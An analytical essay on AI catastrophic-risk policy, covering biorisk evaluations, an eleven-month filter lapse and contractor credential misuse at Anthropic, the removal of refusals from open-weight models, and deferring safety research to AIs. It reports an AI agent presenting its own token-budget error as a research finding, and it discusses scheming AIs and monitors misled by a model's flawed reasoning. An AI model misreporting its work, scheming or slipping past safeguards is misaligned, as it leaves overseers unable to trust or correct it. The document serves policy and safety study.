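In one Anthropic trial, people with PhDs used Opus 4.6 to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic regards 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the level of danger it was testing for. In another test, experts spent two days using the model to look for ideas for novel weapons. They found that it made research faster and broader but didn't consistently produce anything new. It also invented citations and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. Mowshowitz finds that last weakness less reassuring than Anthropic does, because a team may already have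 good judgement and lack only a specific piece of knowledge.

The same model scored 0.60 on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Neither result is enough on its own, because the written questions probably exaggerate the danger, while the trial tested one difficult project with a model that several others have since surpassed.

Trials of written plans also tend to produce larger effects than laboratory trials. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes an earlier trial of written plans in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold. A similar exercise with Meta's Llama 3 found no significant benefit. Opus 4 was also among the models in the laboratory trial, where the estimate was 1.4, but the range around that estimate extends to 2.62, so the two Opus 4 results don't contradict each other.

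For the strongest models, most of the evidence is expert opinion. According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's assessment found that Mythos Preview saves even experts substantial time. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon. It also says that Anthropic relied too heavily on a small number of experts to reach this conclusion, and that one automated test may have understated the model's ability.

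In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, in August, Anthropic thought its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. A model that makes a weapons team much faster without replacing its best scientist can therefore stay below the threshold, although it may add a good deal of risk.

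Such judgements can also become outdated quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that researchers from several universities and companies concluded in December 2024 that language models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI considered its models close to its high-risk level. A laboratory trial of trained biologists using a Mythos-class model would be far more informative than another trial of novices using 2025 models, although the organisers would have to choose harmless tasks and guard the results carefully.

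### From 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50

In February, Anthropic described a novel-weapons catastrophe as a chain of three unlikely events but gave no probabilities. Mowshowitz reports that in August it estimated a 1–10% chance that each potential attacker tries to make such a weapon, and a 1–10% chance that each attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, Anthropic estimates a 5–20% chance over a decade that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

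For one attacker, the lowest and highest combinations are

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

The totals range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of the range are ten times the figure for one attacker, which implies that Anthropic assumed about ten attackers. Mowshowitz asks how many there are, which matters because the total rises almost in proportion to their number.

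The two ends differ by a factor of 400, and it is tempting to settle on something in the middle, such as 1 in 1,000. But expected harm depends on the average, which is much closer to the high end. Someone who thinks the two ends equally likely should use

(1/20,000 + 1/50) ÷ 2 ≈ 1 in 100

Even someone who gives the low figure a 90% chance and the high one a 10% chance gets an average of about 1 in 490, which is forty times the low figure. Almost all of that average comes from the high figure, though it is improbable.

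A less extreme calculation lets each of the three chances fall anywhere in its range and treats each doubling as equally likely, so that 1–2% is as probable as 5–10%. This gives averages of 3.9%, 3.9% and 10.8%. With ten attackers, the total is about 1 in 600 per decade if the three chances are unrelated, and about 1 in 300 if they are all high or all low together. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, at least for the chances of attempting and succeeding, because, as Mowshowitz points out, people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

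He also thinks some of the ranges are too low. Anthropic cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist, and if a programme is already trying to make a novel weapon, the chance of an attempt is 100%. If two of the ten attackers were already trying and every other figure stayed at the top of its range, the total would be about 5.5% per decade instead of 2%. But those programmes might be working only on known weapons, in which case the estimate would not change.

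A developer deciding whether to loosen its filters needs to know how much that would change the risk. If the total risk is 1 in 300 per decade, and a less restricted model makes attempts a quarter more likely and each attempt a quarter more likely to succeed, the risk rises by 56%, or about 0.19 percentage points. To justify the change, protective research that the filters had blocked would have to lower the risk of equally bad catastrophes by at least that much. Anthropic expects such a catastrophe to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. The rise would therefore be at least as harmful as a 1.9-point increase in the chance of another COVID-19.

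### Eleven months without filters

All these comparisons depend on the filters running. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests, so Anthropic could find them later only by searching the raw transcripts.

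Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave).

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

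That is probably right, since most of the conversations were short. But the review was least thorough for the group in which an attacker could most easily have hidden, which would have included anyone who took a red-teaming job in order to ask about weapons. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts from that group is suspicious, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be, at the usual 95% confidence level. With only 378 transcripts to check, staff could have read them all.

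Anthropic had a check that should have caught this kind of error. In a February report, it described regularly sending the same test requests to its own service and to two cloud providers to make sure the filters blocked the same content everywhere. The comparison left out the contractor platforms because Anthropic had not counted them as a source of risk. Anthropic also estimated in the report that a good public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five, and said that a day with the output filters down would be worse than a day with such a jailbreak. The filters had already been down for the contractors every day for about nine months.

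A small gap in coverage can undo most of the benefit of a better filter. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests but doesn't run on 1% of them, about 2% get through. Improving the filter to 99.9% reduces this to 1.1%, while closing the gap instead reduces it to 1%. An attacker who knows about the gap can send every request through it. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

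Nothing terrible happened when 50,000 people used unfiltered models for months, but this is weak evidence against filters. Finding no attacker among 50,000 people is consistent with a rate of about 1 in 17,000, which would mean about 6,000 attackers among a hundred million users. Contractors doing paid tasks are also less likely to attempt an attack than someone who seeks out an unfiltered model for that purpose.

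The gap matters more for exemptions, which deliberately turn off the same filters. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a credential for models outside their assigned work. The credential gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of this, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. Exempt laboratories should be safer than these platforms if Anthropic vets them itself and keeps logging their requests, because it can then at least find out what an impostor asked.

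## Publishing model weights that cannot be recalled

When Anthropic learned that contractors had got into Mythos Preview, it cut off their access within 90 minutes. A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off access, because everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy on computers the developer can't monitor. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Open release therefore has the weakest safeguards and is the hardest to reverse.

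### What a developer gives up

The company that hosts a model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are out. Only protections trained into the model remain, and they are easy to remove. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistance methods in minutes. Sometimes attackers don't need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

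Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding protections later. In a joint study by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining. An attacker can still supply the missing documents, though finding good ones takes some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

A developer that discovers a problem after releasing a model's weights can stop offering downloads, which slows the spread, or publish a safer version. But attackers will keep the old version even if honest users install the new one, so the fix restrains only the people who choose to use it. A software fix, by contrast, protects the machine it is installed on from every attacker.

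### Why release might still lower risk

Trusted access leaves out most defenders, but anyone can download open weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, argues that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital can run an open model without sending its code to another company. American export controls suddenly cut defenders off from Mythos 5, but no government can do that to a hospital that already has the weights.

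Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. But attackers pay these lower prices too. Maintainers of open-source software already have more reported flaws than they can fix, so a cheaper way to find flaws mostly helps organisations that have staff to repair their own code.

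Publishing weights also helps outside researchers study safety. Some experiments require the weights, including part of AISI's work on model transparency. A downloaded model also stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the hosted version. But much of this research can use models well behind the frontier, and a developer could share newer weights with selected laboratories, so safety research is a reason to publish a dangerous model only when neither option would make the research possible.

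Open weights might also stop a few companies or one government from controlling all advanced AI, and so make a permanent dictatorship less likely. This is hard to assess, partly because downloading a model is much easier than running it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Publishing such a model therefore gives more independence to medium-sized countries and companies than to ordinary citizens, and a would-be dictator with a large data centre can download it too.

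### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model protects people only from attackers who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding may delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a small charity usually can't.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so publishing the model now increases the group's expected capability at that point by

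q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. With Commey's illustrative rates, the position after one year is as follows.

| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having none after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

If a model is equally useful to everyone who has it, releasing its weights helps ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they had almost no other way to get the capability.

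Suppose that access for all defenders would prevent 10 units of harm, while access for sophisticated attackers would cause 8 units and access for opportunists would cause 1. Releasing the weights would then prevent about 5.0 units and cause 4.1. If access for opportunists would cause 2 units instead, release would cause 5.1, which is more than it prevents, even before considering that it is permanent. Opportunists matter most in biology, where a single attack could start an epidemic, so the case for open release is weaker there than in cybersecurity.

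Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, but how often depends strongly on the range of assumptions tested. Developers can't decide whether to publish from Commey's model alone, but they can use it to identify what they should try to measure first. The model also gives a reason to include safeguards that experts can remove, since they may still deter casual misuse.

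### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's High danger threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a question about absolute risk. It also asks whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, which is a question about marginal risk.

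In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make an open-weight model as dangerous as they could. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

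| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of retraining | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High | Worse on all but one internal test, about level on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the most capable, often by a little | Not compared |
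| Remaining weakness | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Could not break into any simulated network without hints |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available.

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss before testing it, which is a good way to test an open model because attackers will use whatever they can turn it into. Their comparison with other open models was also cautious, since they didn't retrain the competitors and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they may have underestimated the danger in other ways, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the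 original training data.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse as their comparison, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But that attacker would still have to use OpenAI's service, where the company could notice and close the account. An open model slightly less capable than o3 could therefore be more dangerous.

The study also suggests that light filtering of training data does little to limit a model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in this way.

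### The strongest open models of late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Raschka looked up its score on an index that tracks progress over time, then found the first closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and had grown by a day each day since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

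The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Three months may be too short an estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

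The cyber results are more worrying. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

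Moonshot then removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne reports that the model succeeded 81.0% of the time on the company's own test, versus 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The precautions doubled its failure rate, but it was still better at hacking than K3. By December, K3.1 Pro was the first open model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

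Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted users only in June. On this evidence, its restrictions kept that level of hacking skill from the public for about five months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the head start that defenders got in April was over by 4 November, after almost seven months, which is at the long end of AISI's estimate of the cyber lag.

K3.1 Pro also shows why a test on release day can't put an upper limit on how capable published weights will become. Kimi's launch post describes the model as K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. Anyone with enough skill and money could have started from the same public weights. Few attackers have Moonshot's resources, but some governments do. Wallace and colleagues found that hacking practice barely helped gpt-oss, because the model mostly failed at general skills such as managing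 its time and tools. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of subjects, and its hacking seems to have improved along with its other skills, despite the filtering.

### The rising baseline

Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this would let it publish weights that match models like Mythos 5, which are part of the frontier even though only vetted users can access them. The risk of an open release should instead be measured against what attackers can already use, and by that standard K3.1 Pro probably added considerable risk.

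Even with the right baseline, many small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one. On outside biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their results have margins of error several points wide, so an increase of that size can be hard to distinguish from chance. Ten such increases would add up to 30 to 50 points, yet each developer could truthfully report that its model was only slightly better than the last. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

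Suppose open models now create a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per decade, and each new release raises the existing risk by a tenth. The first release adds only 0.01 percentage points. After 24 releases, or two years at one a month, the risk is almost 1%, and the last release has added 0.09 points, nearly as much as the original risk. A rule that allows any model up to 10% riskier than the best one available would permit all 24. Comparing each model with those available two years earlier would reveal the nearly tenfold increase.

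Developers can reply that someone else would soon have published a similar model. If having such a model in public hands carries a risk of 0.4% a year, and a rival would release one in three months anyway, publishing first adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk. This argument is fair if the rival's release doesn't depend on theirs. But if two developers each expect the other to publish, both can use it, much as companies can cite each other's weak safeguards. Three months is also about the gap Raschka found between open and closed models, so publishing three months early could leave people no time to prepare.

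### Preparing for the spread or preventing it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner thinks preparation time matters most. She accepts that AI could help people carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions, that some will try, and that society isn't ready. But she doesn't think governments can indefinitely keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

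Her reason is that the first model to reach a given level of capability is extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

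Toner calls the interval before a capability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could use this time to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Much of this work doesn't require AI. She also wants to lengthen the buffer through better forecasts of dangerous capabilities and limited delays to their release.

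She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check data centres, and chips would report their location and shut down if smuggled. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and build stronger safeguards into public models. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think publishing such weights could be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons.

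Toner is probably right about the long run. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in four years and $24,000 in eight. Chip controls can't stop purchases that small unless governments monitor almost everyone. But four years is long enough to develop and stockpile some medicines, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a strong case for a temporary ban in biology.

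Publishing weights also gives attackers a model before falling costs would let them train it themselves. It is therefore a mistake to cite Toner's argument as a reason to publish now. She values the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years, and she criticises opponents of nonproliferation who say only that it won't work, because that does nothing about the danger.

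Commey's model makes it possible to compare a longer buffer with faster preparation. Early access protects people only if defenders have used it before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish their preparations, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the buffer in years. Suppose defenders need six months on average and attackers need 1.05 years. A three-month buffer then succeeds 35% of the time. Doubling it to six months raises this to 52%, while halving the defenders' preparation time raises it to 57%. Doing both raises it to 74%.

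Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail, since several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that. For misuse, though, her argument suggests a better condition for publishing a dangerous model than the existence of a similar one. The developer could wait to release the weights until outsiders confirm that specific defences are working, such as DNA screening that covers nearly all suppliers.

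## Using AI for safety research before it is fully trusted

Toner's case for adapting to AI leaves out the danger that AI systems will escape human control. Protection against that danger depends mostly on safety research. Some theorists doubt that humans can do enough of it before much more capable systems arrive. They think developers will have to rely on AI for this research, perhaps before anyone knows whether the AI can be trusted.

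Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny develop this argument in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They define full deference as AIs doing virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and deciding on strategy. Developers would give up human review as a safeguard, and people probably couldn't stop the AIs if they turned out to be hostile.

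People can use AI for safety research without deferring to it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes its aim as an AI researcher that works under human supervision and might help solve alignment. In September the company reported that it already had the equivalent of a research intern, able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Supervised work like this doesn't require weaker safeguards, so the argument for deference has to rest on the extra safety work AIs could do if people stopped checking it.

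### A careful developer with a short lead

The argument assumes a fairly responsible developer that leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. Its AIs are good at programming and other work that people can check, and tests have found no hostile aims. A less careful rival is about to build something dangerous. Preventing a catastrophe would take people many years of work on alignment, negotiation and strategy, but the developer has only months.

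Greenblatt and Stastny expect developers to find it increasingly hard to compete without deferring to AIs. They also think people will eventually be unable to control very capable AIs in any case. They would therefore defer early, to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker AIs are less likely to be *schemers*, which pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own, and they are easier to oversee before the handover.

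A more capable AI would work faster, but that wouldn't save much time. An AI no smarter than a top human expert might still run more than 30 times as fast as a person, while people would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover. If the preparation takes three months and the AI then does work that would take people 20 months, the whole process takes four months at 20 times human speed and just over three months at 500 times.

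The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. If they are trustworthy and wise enough to make their successors more so, each generation improves on the last, a condition that Greenblatt and Stastny call the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first generation has ten serious flaws. After five more generations, fewer than two remain if each generation has 30% fewer than the one before, but there are about 37 if each has 30% more. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but they don't know how hard it is to get into.

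Keeping AIs trustworthy as they improve also takes time, which a careless rival won't spend. They call this extra effort a tax and measure it against the effort of making the AIs more capable. If a developer could reach a stable position in T months without the extra effort, then roughly

lead needed = tax × T

If T is three months, a 50% tax requires a lead of six weeks, while a tenfold tax requires two and a half years. Greenblatt and Stastny consider both a negligible tax and a tenfold one possible. They expect the tax to fall as AI improves, because they think safety work depends more on thought and less on computing power than capabilities work does. The AIs might also gain time by negotiating with rivals or helping them adopt safer methods. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively estimate that, given a good start and a lead of about a month, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of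 managing the risks.

### The risk that deference accepts

The 90% figure is not the chance that deference works. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that researchers have separately dealt with scheming and with other problems that could make tests badly misleading, such as tampering with the training data. Let p be the probability that the AIs really are trustworthy and capable enough at the start, and suppose that deferring to any others ends in catastrophe. The risk from deference is then

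1 − 0.9p

or 28% if p is 80%. If the alternative to deference carries a risk q, deference is safer only when

p > (1 − q)/0.9

If the alternative has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, p has to be above 78%, but if that chance is 60%, p only has to be above 44%. A developer facing the higher risk could therefore be right to defer to AIs that are more likely than not to be unsuitable. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that if time is running out, deference might still be extremely risky when it becomes the better choice.

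The same formula shows the value of more time. If a few months of further testing and training raised p from 80% to 90%, the risk would fall from 28% to 19%, so the delay would be worthwhile unless it added more than nine percentage points of risk from elsewhere. Greenblatt and Stastny say that deferring to AI in a rush poses huge risks and gaining time would be much better. They think deferring in a rush is probably the best strategy for a developer that can't gain time, but they don't argue for this in their post. The post doesn't support rushing when a developer could wait.

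The developer would take the risk at the handover, while the benefit would arrive over the following months as the AIs improved their successors and built defences against rivals, terrorists and other dangers. Greenblatt and Stastny aren't optimistic about recovering after deferring to schemers, so a mistake would probably be irreversible.

### What it costs to check the work

How much deference adds depends on how hard it is for people to check the AI's work. Suppose an AI works s times as fast as a person, and checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to do it. Research under full human checking is then faster than unaided human research by a factor of

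1/(c + 1/s)

For an AI that works 50 times as fast as a person, this gives:

| Time needed to check, as a share of doing the work | Speed-up with checking | Speed-up without checking | Gain from not checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 33 times | 50 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 8 times | 50 times | 6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 50 times | 26 times |

Programs that people can test automatically belong near the top of the table, so developers have little reason to stop checking them. Strategy and the more philosophical parts of alignment belong near the bottom, where deferring to the AI offers the largest gain but people are least able to tell whether it is doing the work well.

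Some safety work falls in between, such as Claude Sonnet 5's search of the contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. One person spending a minute on each exchange would have needed more than a thousand working years. Staff could read the few conversations that needed a closer look, but they would have had to read a large sample of the rest to find out what the model had missed.

### What AI researchers can do so far

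AI systems are now very good at research tasks with clear answers. METR measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

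Models do worse on tasks closer to safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a standard part of safety research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the article also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These findings are consistent only if a design can reach METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

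Results inside companies are also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. METR estimates a similar success rate, 50%, on tasks of 27 hours, roughly ten times as long. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a developer that relied on METR's estimate could badly overestimate how much of its own research it can hand over. OpenAI's agents also failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

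Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious weakness in an AI that had to judge safety research.

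*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from Epoch's previous round in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same error in a safety team's test for dangerous abilities would have made a model look safer than it was.

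These weaknesses may not last. The best average score was 65% in Epoch's October round and 82% a month later, a 17-point rise if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch already partly automates one routine task, making basic charts. But even at 82%, somebody has to find and correct the remaining faults, which nobody would do under full deference.

### Whether protection keeps up

More research output doesn't necessarily mean less risk. OpenAI reports that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. A safety result also reduces risk only if it is correct and developers use it.

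Suppose human researchers produce 10 safety results a year, 8 of them sound, while AIs produce 100, 60 of them sound. The AIs produce far more good results, but also 40 bad ones instead of 2. If nobody can tell which results are sound, a safeguard that depends on three results chosen at random has a 51% chance of relying only on sound ones if humans did the research, and a 22% chance if AIs did. To benefit from the extra research, a developer needs a way to find the bad results, and human review is the main check that deferring to AIs removes.

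The evidence that AI speeds up the development of more capable AI is much clearer. METR investigated this at Anthropic using internal data and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

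The public can't examine most of the grounds for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also significantly uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. But even the low end of METR's range would be a substantial acceleration.

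Guest and colleagues described the danger in 2023 as the *relative progress problem*. Society should want safeguards to advance quickly relative to capabilities, but some alignment work may advance capabilities more. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the current pace. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, the capability arrives in 12 months. If AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, researchers complete only 18 months' worth of work by then, instead of 24. Governments have half as long to pass laws, and AI may not speed them up at all.

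Alignment work can upset the balance because an AI that does what its developer wants is more useful, so it can speed up other research and attract investment. Developers may also learn things from alignment research that help them build more capable systems. A model can also become more obedient to its users without becoming safer. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI.

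To limit the problem, they advise governments and charities to fund the alignment work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it increases AI's usefulness. They also suggest sharing some findings only with groups working to reduce AI risk.

Greenblatt and Stastny similarly reply that developers can improve the skills that safety research needs and companies tend to neglect, such as reasoning clearly about confusing questions with little feedback. If AIs become good at this work before they acquire more dangerous abilities, developers can hand the work to weaker systems and have more time afterwards. This is a good reply as long as the improvement is narrow. They concede that making AIs more useful in general would accelerate AI progress, and they worry that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep building more capable models.

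The companies acknowledge part of the problem. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. OpenAI writes that the possible benefits to alignment don't mean that "rapid RSI [recursive self-improvement] is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this process because alignment might not keep up. A developer that expects to benefit from AI-run safety research should therefore estimate how much that research has accelerated, as METR did for capabilities, and show that safety research has sped up more than capabilities have.

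### When the researcher shares the flaw

An AI with a hidden flaw may also fail to notice the same flaw in other systems, or build it into their successors. Anthropic has already had this kind of problem, when Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also misled the monitors reading it.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous results and their errors are independent, only 1% of those results get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses instead come from a flaw they share, about 5.3% get past both, and a thousand more reviewers with the same flaw would still miss 5%.

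Greenblatt and Stastny suggest combining AIs that reason in different ways. They also point out that the best human experts disagree strongly about AI safety, and guess that AIs with equally good judgement would be enough, partly because the AIs could run many experiments to settle the disagreements. This answers the objection fairly well for honest mistakes, provided the AIs' errors differ. It doesn't address AIs that deliberately produce bad safety research, because the post sets scheming aside. Greenblatt and Stastny recognise that results from tests on scheming AIs might not carry over to trustworthy ones, and would give priority to eliminating scheming if the AIs were clearly scheming.

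To deal with the difficulty of checking, they propose testing AIs on questions that people can answer, then establishing that good performance carries over to questions people can't. They admit that conditions would differ massively from those in any test once people really deferred to AIs. METR's results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that performance carries over, because AIs' great skill at coding has not brought equal skill at designing evaluations.

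Partial deference is a more convincing answer. A developer could rely on AIs for the kinds of research they have proved good at and leave the main strategic decisions to people. This would be slower than full deference, since people would remain a bottleneck on the hardest questions. Greenblatt and Stastny expect some partial deference well before full deference, but they think human work would eventually become too slow to compete. Until then, the developer could stop relying on the AIs if something went wrong.

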